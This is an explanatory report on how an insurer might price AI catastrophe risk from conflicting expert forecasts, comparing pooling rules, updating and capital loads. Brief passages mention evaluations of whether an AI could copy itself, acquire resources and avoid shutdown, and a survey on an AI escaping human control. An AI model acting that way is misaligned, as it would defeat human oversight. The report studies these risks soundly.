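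The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers varied much more. With 120 experts rating this risk, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Some experts must have given more than 50%, and many well under the average. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed about severity most sharply in the tails.

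An underwriter would have trouble using even the averages. The top level of harm covers financial losses of more than $100 billion, but also the global collapse of democracy or privacy, which might produce no insurance claims. The scale also does not separate one huge loss from many small ones. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Millions of small frauds could therefore add up to a catastrophe on this scale without causing an accumulation problem for any insurer.

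The insurer also cannot combine the 24 risks into one probability, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a joint probability from their results.

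The LEAP question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage has a similar problem. One airliner crash caused by an AI error could kill 50 people while causing a tiny fraction of $100 billion in damage. An insurer covering the first few hundred million dollars of a developer's liability might still find the question useful, because one such crash could exhaust that coverage. The two groups also estimated that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying the median expert's 62% chance of an event by 2050 by 25% gives about a 16% chance by the end of 2031, or 3% a year. This estimate doesn't account for the chance that a court would hold an insured company responsible.

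Of the institute's questions, the one about cybercrime is closest to the data insurers already collect. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cybercrime. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. An insurer could use these figures to project everyday fraud claims, but they provide little evidence about a single attack that hits thousands of customers at once.

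### Forecasters' record on AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
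|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups were surprised all four times. Anyone who underestimated progress in language models in general would have missed all four questions, so these mistakes are weaker evidence about the forecasters' skill than mistakes on four unrelated questions would be.

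Later forecasts were also too cautious. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

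An insurer should not raise every expert's probability of an AI disaster just because forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores. A benchmark score is only one step towards a loss, and forecasters have overestimated a later step. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use the AI models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three main tasks, against 12% of those without it. In the trial, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed them.

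The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since only about four or five people succeeded in each group, but it does show that 27% was much too high. Superforecasters came closest, and virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40% for the group using AI. Specialists had done better than superforecasters on the AI benchmarks, so this reversal is a further reason to score experts separately on each link in the chain.

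### Whether testing would narrow the gap

Under Cooke's classical model, an analyst could use resolved questions like these as seed questions and give more weight to the people who answered them best. In the tournament, this would not have shown whose view of catastrophe to trust, because the institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero.

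One reason may be that there was little skill for the test to detect. The most and least accurate groups of experts and superforecasters differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing will happen can build an excellent record on such questions, but that record is no evidence that she can estimate the probability of a rare event.

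The outbreak survey is slightly more encouraging, because the forecasters who scored best on a test disagreed less. Parry and colleagues tested the forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial and analyzed the 15 highest scorers separately. Their median probability of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725%. The ratio between the quartiles fell from 200 to about 73, but the pure premium on the hypothetical $100 million policy would still range from $10,000 to $725,000. Quartiles based on 15 people are also unreliable, and ten of the 15 were superforecasters, so the test may have selected for a type of forecaster as much as for knowledge of biology.

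Better evidence about AI might not close the gap between forecasters. Parry and colleagues asked people how their forecasts would change if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%. The median outbreak probability rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That is a large change for one experiment, but small compared with the differences between forecasters.

Experts' forecasts of how new evidence would change their estimates can also be unreliable. In the earlier biorisk study, the median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI had already done so when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the median for an almost identical event was still 0.3%. Because the panels had different members, the result does not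 prove that any expert changed their mind about what the test meant. Even so, an insurer that had built the fivefold increase into its pricing formula would have charged five times the price implied by the later panel's median.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem. Disagreement between groups of experts also makes it harder to judge the AI models that some researchers use to simulate them, because it is unclear which group the models should match.

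### What debate left unresolved

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters had months to argue in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the organisers had hoped the two groups would converge on good predictions, but that they did not. Both groups were given the same precise definition of the event, so vague language cannot explain all of their disagreement.

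The participants' backgrounds may explain some of the disagreement. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The choice of panel members can push an estimate up or down, and may have done so when RMS chose four hurricane scientists who all expected more storms.

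Rosenberg and colleagues asked the sceptical and concerned groups to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, in expectation, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

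In the 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected those accidents to prompt protective laws before anything could kill 10% of humanity. If that happens, an insurer could face several costly but survivable events and never the largest one. A low probability of global catastrophe therefore does not imply a low pure premium.

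Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability also does not show how much evidence an expert has. One expert may say 25% after weighing strong evidence on both sides, and another may say it with almost no evidence either way. Lohn recommends asking separately about the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it.

Discussion and new evidence did bring forecasts closer together in the outbreak survey. Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 participants saw the laboratory results and one another's answers, then forecast again. Twenty-six lowered their probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers covered a notably narrower range. Because participants saw both together, the researchers cannot tell how much of the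 convergence came from the laboratory results and how much from a wish to agree with the others.

The sceptical and concerned groups also gave much closer estimates when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon such harm might come and what form it would take, and the price of a one-year policy depends on both.

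## Combining probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude

An insurer with conflicting forecasts still has to turn them into one pure premium, and the formula it uses can change the price several hundredfold. Suppose it plans to sell a one-year policy that pays its full $100 million limit if one precisely defined AI failure happens during the year, and nothing otherwise. Five experts put the probability at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Taken separately, their answers imply pure premiums of $1 million, $100,000, $10,000, $1,000 and $100.

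These experts disagree more than the forecasters in the outbreak survey, whose quartiles differed by a factor of 200, but the round numbers make the effect of each pooling rule easy to see. Every expert in the table has the same weight.

| Pooling rule | Pooled annual probability | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.22% | $222,220 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.01% | $10,021 |
| Geometric mean | 0.01% | $10,000 |
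| Median | 0.01% | $10,000 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.00045% | $450 |

### How the rules work

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) presents the arithmetic, harmonic and log-odds means as members of one family. The analyst converts each probability to another scale, takes an ordinary average there, and converts the result back.

Linear pooling leaves the probabilities as they are. If the experts' probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the pooled probability is

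p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, this is the arithmetic mean. Cooke's classical model also pools linearly, but with performance weights.

Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the experts' probabilities. If five experts answer 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, the average exponent is −4 and the result is 1 in 10,000. This rule has a flaw when probabilities are large. If one expert gives a 1% chance of failure and another gives 99%, the geometric mean is about 10% for failure and about 10% for no failure, although the two must add up to 100%.

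Log-odds pooling avoids this by averaging the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p):

ln[p/(1 − p)] = w₁ ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + … + wₙ ln[pₙ/(1 − pₙ)].

The two experts' estimates of 1% and 99% now average to 50%. As *Aggregating forecasts* notes, rescaling the two geometric means to add up to 1 gives the same answer. For rare events, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the geometric and log-odds premiums in the table differ by only $21.

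The harmonic mean averages waiting times. The five experts expect to wait 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years for a failure. The average wait is 222,220 years, which is a rate of 0.00045% a year. This could help someone estimate how long a system will last on average. It is a poor guide to next year's claims, because about 90% of the average wait comes from the least worried expert.

### One policy or two

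Suppose the failure can result from an attack or an accident, but not both in the same year. The first, third and fifth experts think attacks make up 90% of the risk, while the second and fourth think accidents do. The insurer could sell one policy for both causes or a separate policy for each.

With linear pooling, the pure premiums are about $184,000 for attacks and $38,000 for accidents, which add up to $222,000, the same as for the single policy. With geometric pooling, they are about $3,700 and $2,400, a total of $6,100, so a customer could save almost 40% by buying the same cover as two policies instead of one.

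Linear pooling is consistent under marginalisation, meaning that the analyst gets the same result whether they add up the probabilities of separate causes before or after pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) cites a proof that, with more than two outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that both preserves any answer on which all the experts agree and gives each event a probability that depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

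*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses a similar example against log-odds pooling. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each outcome should get one-third, but log-odds pooling gives each 32.5%. A commenter replied that the analyst could rescale the answers to add up to 100%. The original poster objected that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the second and third.

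### Learning something before the policy starts

Log-odds pooling has the advantage of giving the same result whether the insurer pools the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence, provided the experts agree on how much the evidence changes the odds. Suppose a security audit finds a weakness, and all five experts agree that this multiplies the odds of a failure by ten. Log-odds pooling gives about 0.1% in either order. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 2.18% if the insurer pools first and 2.06% if the experts update first, a difference of about $123,000 in the pure premium.

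Statisticians call a rule for combining probabilities externally Bayesian if combining experts' probabilities and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each expert's probabilities on that evidence and then combining them. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that logarithmic pools have this property when the weights add up to 1, and cites a proof that no other rule of the same general type does.

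The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the linear pool goes wrong only if the insurer keeps the weights equal. An expert who thinks a failure is likely also thinks a bad audit is likely, so a bad audit is slight evidence in her favour. If the insurer raises her weight to reflect this, it gets 2.18% in either order. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) also describes each expert's influence in arithmetic pooling as rising or falling as evidence arrives.

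*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* states that no formula with fixed weights is consistent in both ways unless it adopts one expert's answers. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that these tests are misguided because a pooled distribution is not any single person's belief and so need not behave like one. That may be reasonable for a scientific report, but an insurer bases its prices on its pooled probabilities, and customers or brokers can exploit inconsistencies in those prices.

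### One very high or very low answer

The rules also react differently when one expert changes her answer or leaves the panel.

| Change to the panel | Arithmetic mean | Log-odds mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $222,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Most worried expert says 1 in 10 | $2.02 million | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Least worried expert says 1 in a trillion | $222,000 | $630 | $10,000 |
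| Least worried expert says zero | $222,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Most worried expert leaves | $28,000 | $3,200 | $5,500 |
| Least worried expert leaves | $278,000 | $32,000 | $55,000 |

With the arithmetic mean, the most worried expert accounts for 90% of the premium, and the least worried could change her estimate by a factor of a million without moving the premium by more than $20. Log-odds pooling reduces the premium on a $100 million policy to zero if any one expert answers zero, whatever the other four answer. Few experts can tell 1 in a million from 1 in a trillion, so an insurer that used log-odds pooling would be relying on the part of the estimates its experts knew least about.

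Extreme answers barely change the median, which is useful when some of them may be mistakes. But the median would also stay at $10,000 if the two most worried experts found a serious fault and raised their estimates to 50%.

### Why the expected payment follows the arithmetic mean

Suppose the insurer believes that exactly one of the five experts is right and gives each a 20% chance. It then imagines selling 5 million one-year policies, with each expert's estimate correct for 1 million of them. The first million would produce 10,000 full losses, and the others 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The insurer would pay 11,111 claims of $100 million each, for a total of about $1.1 trillion, or $222,220 per policy.

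At the geometric premium of $10,000, the insurer would collect only $50 billion. This would fall short because its payments are proportional to the probability of a loss, not to the logarithm of that probability. On average, a policy on which the most worried expert is right costs the insurer $990,000 more than the premium, while one on which the least worried expert is right costs only $9,900 less.

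More generally, if wᵢ is the insurer's credence that expert i is right and L is the limit, the pure premium is

L × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ).

The insurer does not have to give every expert equal credence. But if it thinks there is a 1% chance that the most worried expert is right, that alone adds $10,000 to the pure premium. Anyone who considers $10,000 enough for the whole policy must therefore give her less than a 1% chance of being right.

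The choice of scoring rule helps explain why forecasters often prefer log-odds pooling to the arithmetic mean. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows that, under the quadratic score, the arithmetic mean gives the largest guaranteed improvement over copying the forecast of an expert picked at random. Under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a forecaster when an event they called almost impossible happens, log-odds pooling does. An insurer with a fixed limit gains or loses money in proportion to the error in its probability, so it has little reason to use the logarithmic score when setting its price.

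### Shared evidence and noisy answers

The argument for the arithmetic mean assumes that the experts hold rival theories, only one of which is true. But real experts read many of the same papers, and each may have part of the answer, so the right way to combine their probabilities depends on how they reached them.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that geometric pooling is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence. Averaging their log odds avoids counting that evidence twice. If each expert has independent evidence, the analyst should count all of it, and needs to know where the experts started. If they began with the same prior odds, the combined odds are

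prior odds × (odds₁ ÷ prior odds) × … × (odds₅ ÷ prior odds).

In the five-expert example, this method can give very different premiums depending on the probability the experts started from. If they all started from 1 in 1,000, combining their evidence gives a probability of 1 in 100 million and a pure premium of $1. If they started from 1 in 10,000, the result is still 1 in 10,000, and the premium is $10,000. If they started from 1 in 100,000, the result is about 50%, and the premium is $50 million. The experts' stated probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the analyst also needs the facilitator to record their starting probabilities.

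Extreme answers may also be noise. Suppose the five experts have seen the same evidence, but each misreads it by a random factor. The geometric mean is then a sensible central estimate, but with only five answers, it is imprecise. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard error is a factor of about five in either direction. The insurer must average its payment over all the plausible probabilities, and the high ones raise that average to about 3.8 times what the central estimate implies. The pure premium would be about $38,000, well below $222,000.

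A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a case where the arithmetic mean clearly fails. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and one puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying.

Another commenter answered with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. Since the probabilities alone can't distinguish the two cases, an insurer should ask the most worried expert for her reasons before trimming her answer as an outlier.

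### The debate over averaging AI forecasts

Since 2021, people on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many discuss AI risk, have argued about which average to use. *Aggregating forecasts* cites a theoretical reason for averaging log odds, consistency under updating, and an empirical one. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Log-odds pooling beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and did better still when the researchers made the pooled forecast more extreme by raising its odds to a power greater than 1.

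One participant in the forum debate tested the rules on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.138 for the arithmetic mean and 0.130 for log-odds pooling. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered these scores to 0.122 and 0.116, a larger improvement than switching from the arithmetic mean to log-odds pooling.

Supporters of the arithmetic mean explain these results by pointing out that averaging log odds usually gives a forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which helps if the forecasters as a group are too cautious. Metaculus forecasters were too cautious before 2020 but much less so afterwards. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines repeated forecasts by an AI system, log-odds averaging did not consistently beat arithmetic averaging.

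This evidence doesn't test the rules on probabilities like those in the insurance example. The Metaculus comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, and only the most worried of the five experts gave a probability in that range. Making forecasts more extreme would also be reckless here, because a power of 1.5, which improved the Metaculus forecasts, would turn the pooled 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 1,000,000 and cut the pure premium to $100.

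A simulation posted in reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a clearer reason to favour log odds. The simulated experts all watch the same evidence accumulate, but each stops at a random time and does not know how much she has missed. Those who stop later have seen more evidence and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so extreme forecasts deserve more weight. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The simulation could describe a panel whose least worried expert has studied a system's safeguards most closely, but it would not fit one where she has never heard of the attack that worries everyone else.

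The choice of average changed one estimate of AI risk by a factor of about six. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people about the steps that would have to occur before an AI system escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. Bates combined answers from different people into many synthetic forecasts and took the geometric mean of their odds, which gave a probability of 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was about 9.7%. The two averages fell on opposite sides of 3%, which the charitable fund that ran the essay contest Bates had entered gave as an example of a figure low enough to change its priorities.

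Critics replied that a subjective probability should be a fair betting price, which requires the arithmetic mean. One critic imagined a game in which the player's chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The overall chance of winning is the arithmetic mean, 25%, so the player gains $5 on average. Log-odds pooling gives 9%, which would lead the player to turn down the bet.

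Others objected more strongly to how Bates had built the synthetic forecasts. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next, but combining different people's answers loses that correlation. These critics would have preferred to calculate each person's overall probability before combining the results.

Bates regarded the choice of average as secondary and wanted readers to look at the whole distribution, in which low-risk worlds were more likely than high-risk ones. A charity can use that distribution to decide which research to fund, but an insurer has to quote one price. The averages also differ widely for the 20% and 0.12% that the concerned and sceptical groups gave in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%, and their log-odds mean is 1.7%.

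By the end of the debate, some supporters of averaging log odds had accepted the arithmetic mean for forecasts that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. They still preferred log odds when the experts had already weighed one another's arguments. On this view, an insurer could use the arithmetic mean when one expert assumes that providers share a common weakness and another assumes they do not.

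### Performance weights and the most worried expert

With linear pooling, the pure premium depends mostly on the weight given to the expert who gives the highest probability. The table divides the remaining weight equally among the other four. Analysts can use seed questions to choose the weights without judging the experts' conclusions.

| Weight on the most worried expert | Pure premium |
|---|---|
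| 0% | $28,000 |
| 1% | $37,000 |
| 20% | $222,000 |
| 50% | $514,000 |
| 100% | $1 million |

The ice-sheet study showed that an expert's performance weight can be anything from zero to one, depending on the choice of seed questions. If the weight of the most worried expert here varied that much, the premium could change by a factor of 36 or more even if no one changed their opinion about AI.

If one expert received all the weight, as often happens, the pure premium could be anywhere from $100 to $1 million. Because the result would be one person's view, it would be consistent in both of the ways that pooling rules usually are not. But anyone who saw only the pooled answer would not know that the experts disagreed.

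The weights would be more convincing if the seed questions tested the point the experts disagreed on. Suppose the most worried expert's estimate is high because she expects attackers to reach many customers before anyone notices. Seed questions about how quickly past intrusions spread would then be relevant, and a poor score on them would be a fair reason to reduce her weight.

Choosing the panel has the same effect as choosing weights. If the insurer leaves out the most worried expert, the pure premium falls by 87.5%. If it adds a colleague who read the same report as she did and also says 1 in 100, the premium rises to about $352,000, although the colleague adds no new information. An insurer should therefore choose the experts and set the rules for excluding them before seeing their answers.

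### Updating after claims and claim-free years

The insurer can also update the weights as it gains experience. Suppose it starts with a 20% credence in each of five experts, who never revise their estimates. After each year, the insurer multiplies each expert's weight by the probability she gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. This is the same Bayesian updating that combines expert judgment with a loss record, but with only five possible loss rates.

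Ten years without a claim barely change the price, because even the most worried expert gave them a 90% chance and each of the others gave them at least 99%. Her weight falls from 20% to 18.5%, and the pooled probability falls from 0.22% to 0.21%. A full loss is much more informative, because she considered it ten times as likely as the next most worried expert did. If one occurs in the first year, her weight rises to 90% and the pooled probability rises to 0.91%.

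| Experience | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling, updated weights | Log-odds pooling, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $222,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 claim-free years | $207,000 | $9,100 | $10,000 |
| 100 claim-free years | $110,000 | $4,800 | $10,000 |
| One full loss in the first year | $909,000 | $775,000 | $10,000 |

An insurer using linear pooling would roughly quadruple its price after the loss. An insurer using log-odds pooling with updated weights would have to raise its price about 77-fold, because its earlier price barely reflected the most worried expert's estimate.

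With fixed weights, log-odds pooling gives the same forecast whatever claims occur. Each expert is certain of her own annual rate, so she treats the years as independent, and they remain independent in the pooled forecast. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists this property, called factorization preservation, among those that logarithmic pools satisfy. It can be useful when the independence is real. Here the insurer would still charge $10,000 even after several full losses in a row. In practice the experts would change their minds after the first loss, but the insurer should not depend on that.

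An insurer should also convert each expert's long-range forecast to an annual probability before pooling the forecasts. If the five experts in the example stated the probability of at least one failure in the next 100 years, the arithmetic mean would be about 14.8%. Converting that mean to a constant annual rate gives 0.16%, or a pure premium of $160,000 instead of $222,000. The constant rate is too low for the first year because it spreads the risk evenly over the century. Under the linear pool, the risk is highest at the start and falls with each year without a failure, because the most worried expert's forecast gets less weight.

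### Why disagreement links years and policies

Under an arithmetic pool, the insurer's results in different years are correlated even if each expert thinks the years are independent. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* shows that such a pool is equivalent to drawing one expert at random at the start and using her probabilities from then on. Every year is therefore dangerous if the draw selects the most worried expert and almost safe if it selects the least worried.

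In the example, the chance of a loss in both of the first two years is about 1 in 50,000. If the insurer treated 0.22% as a known annual probability and the years as independent, it would calculate about 1 in 200,000. The chance is higher even if the true annual risk stays constant, because a first loss shows that the risk was probably high all along, which raises the insurer's estimate of the chance of a second.

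Policies sold in the same year are linked in the same way. Suppose the insurer sells the $100 million policy to 1,000 companies whose systems would fail independently, and the five experts disagree about the failure rate that applies to all of them. The insurer expects about 2.2 losses. If the failure rate were known to be 0.22%, the chance of ten or more losses would be about 1 in 9,000. But if the most worried expert is right, the insurer should expect ten losses, and the chance of ten or more is about 54%. If the insurer gives her a 20% chance of being right, the overall chance of ten or more losses is about 11%, roughly 1,000 times as high as if the rate were known, so the insurer needs much more capital. Selling to another 1,000 companies would not remove this risk, because their losses would depend on the same disputed rate.

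## How disagreement adds to capital and premium

With linear pooling, the five experts' pure premium of about $222,000 is the same as if they had all agreed on 0.22%. Insurers still tend to charge more when experts disagree. One good reason is that disagreement makes it harder for insurers to know how much capital they would need in a bad year.

### What insurers charge when their advisers disagree

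Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested 80 people who worked for American insurers, about two-thirds of them actuaries. In an online questionnaire in 2008, the participants imagined covering 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. In the scenarios, two modelling firms estimated the annual probability of damage. The firms either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one confident that it was 0.5% and the other that it was 2%. The participants gave the lowest premium they would accept.

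| Annual premium, one-year policy | Both firms: 1% | Both firms: 0.5% to 2% | One firm 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, average | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood, average | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane, average | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three, average | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| All three, median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

The average premium was 25% higher when advisers agreed on a range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when their advice conflicted. Premiums for flood and hurricane were higher under conflicting advice than under an agreed range, but premiums for fire were lower. Only the fire difference was statistically significant, so the experiment provides little evidence that insurers generally dislike conflicting advice more than an agreed range. Cabantous's *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), an earlier survey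 of 78 French actuaries, did find higher premiums for conflicting advice than for an agreed range.

The 25% and 30% figures overstate the insurers' dislike of ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% for the comparison because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but expected claims follow the arithmetic mean, which is 1.25%, or $1,250 a home. An insurer that gave 0.5% and 2% equal weight and did not mind ambiguity would therefore charge 25% more than for a known 1%. The average premium exceeded expected claims by 28% when the firms agreed on 1%, by 28% when they agreed on the range and by 33% when their advice conflicted.

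To address this problem, the researchers ran a second test using the arithmetic mean, which still showed a significant extra charge. However, they put the expected claim at $1,125 instead of $1,250, and correcting this error removes more than a third of the dollar difference they found. The medians are stronger evidence of an ambiguity load. The median insurer charged exactly the expected claim when the probability was known, 20% more than the corrected expected claim for the agreed range, and 54% more for conflicting advice.

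The questionnaire also asked the insurers whether their advisers were competent. For fire, all of them judged both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms conflicted. For hurricanes, 66% did when the firms agreed and 69% when they conflicted, and about half of the insurers found it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact probability. AI underwriters may react more like the hurricane group, since few would expect AI experts to agree. Distrust of the advisers does not fully explain the prices, because conflict reduced confidence in the firms most for fire, yet insurers charged less for fire coverage when the firms conflicted than when they agreed on a range.

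These were hypothetical prices from volunteers recruited through trade associations, and each version of a scenario had fewer than 30 answers. The advisers' probabilities also differed only by a factor of four. We cannot infer from these prices what the same insurers would charge if the probabilities differed by a factor of 10,000.

### How disagreement enters the capital load

In a 1992 survey by Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther, most of the actuaries who explained their reasoning started from the expected loss. Many then added a rough allowance for ambiguity, such as 25%. A formula that includes the cost of capital gives a firmer basis for the extra charge:

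premium = expected loss + y × (capital with the new policy − capital without it).

Here y is the annual cost of capital, such as 10%. The formula describes an insurer that maximizes expected profit but must keep its chance of ruin below a set level, such as 1 in 200. Capital here covers the whole loss in a bad year, including expected claims.

Disagreement can change the capital, because experts may differ about how large the 1-in-200-year loss is. Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, propose that an insurer look at the most and least pessimistic estimates and choose how much weight to give each. Economists call this an α-maxmin rule. The insurer holds the smallest amount of capital x for which

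α × (highest probability that losses exceed x) + (1 − α) × (lowest probability that losses exceed x) ≤ 1/200.

An insurer with α = 1 plans for the most pessimistic estimate, and one with α = 0 plans for the most optimistic. The value of α reflects the insurer's attitude to ambiguity, not its belief about which expert is right, so two insurers who consider every expert equally credible could still choose different values.

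Suppose several models give the same year-to-year variation in a portfolio's losses, but their estimates of the average loss range from $20 million to $60 million, with every value equally likely. The rule then adds (2α − 1) × $20 million to the capital, where $20 million is half the width of the range. The disagreement adds nothing at α = 0.5 and $20 million at α = 1, and holding that extra $20 million costs about $2 million a year. At α = 0, the disagreement would reduce the capital by $20 million.

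Dietz and Walker prove that α = 0.5 is the neutral point when the models are symmetric around a central one. When α is above 0.5, a more ambiguous portfolio needs at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one with the same central estimate. Expert opinions about rare disasters are often lopsided, so they often don't meet the symmetry condition.

### Tests on hurricane models in Florida and Dominica

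Dietz and a colleague later applied a version of the rule to two sets of hurricane models. Their version averages the highest and lowest capital requirements instead of the probabilities. In Florida, they used 15 models of future hurricane activity to estimate losses on about 5 million homes. In Dominica, they used one hurricane model but six assumptions about how well 3,000 low-income homes would withstand the wind.

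They compared the results with two common ways of blending models. Frequency blending averages the probabilities of a given loss, as linear pooling does. Severity blending averages the losses at a given probability, which is the same as averaging experts' percentiles. Each method produces a single loss curve, from which the insurer reads its 1-in-200-year loss. The table's figures are based on a 10% cost of capital, equal weights for all models, and an insurer with no policies outside the portfolio.

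| | Florida | Dominica |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss, averaged over the models | $3.8 billion | $185,000 |
| Premium, frequency blending | about $9.8 billion | about $720,000 |
| Premium, severity blending | about $10.5 billion | about $860,000 |
| Premium, α = 0.5 | $11.3 billion | $934,000 |
| Premium, α = 1 | $13.6 billion | $1.33 million |
| Premiums from one model at a time | $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion | $470,000 to $1.4 million |

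In both places, blending gave a lower premium than α = 0.5 did. An insurer that blends models can therefore set the same price as one that likes ambiguity, even if its managers think they are neutral about it. In Florida, frequency blending gave a lower premium than 12 of the 15 individual models did.

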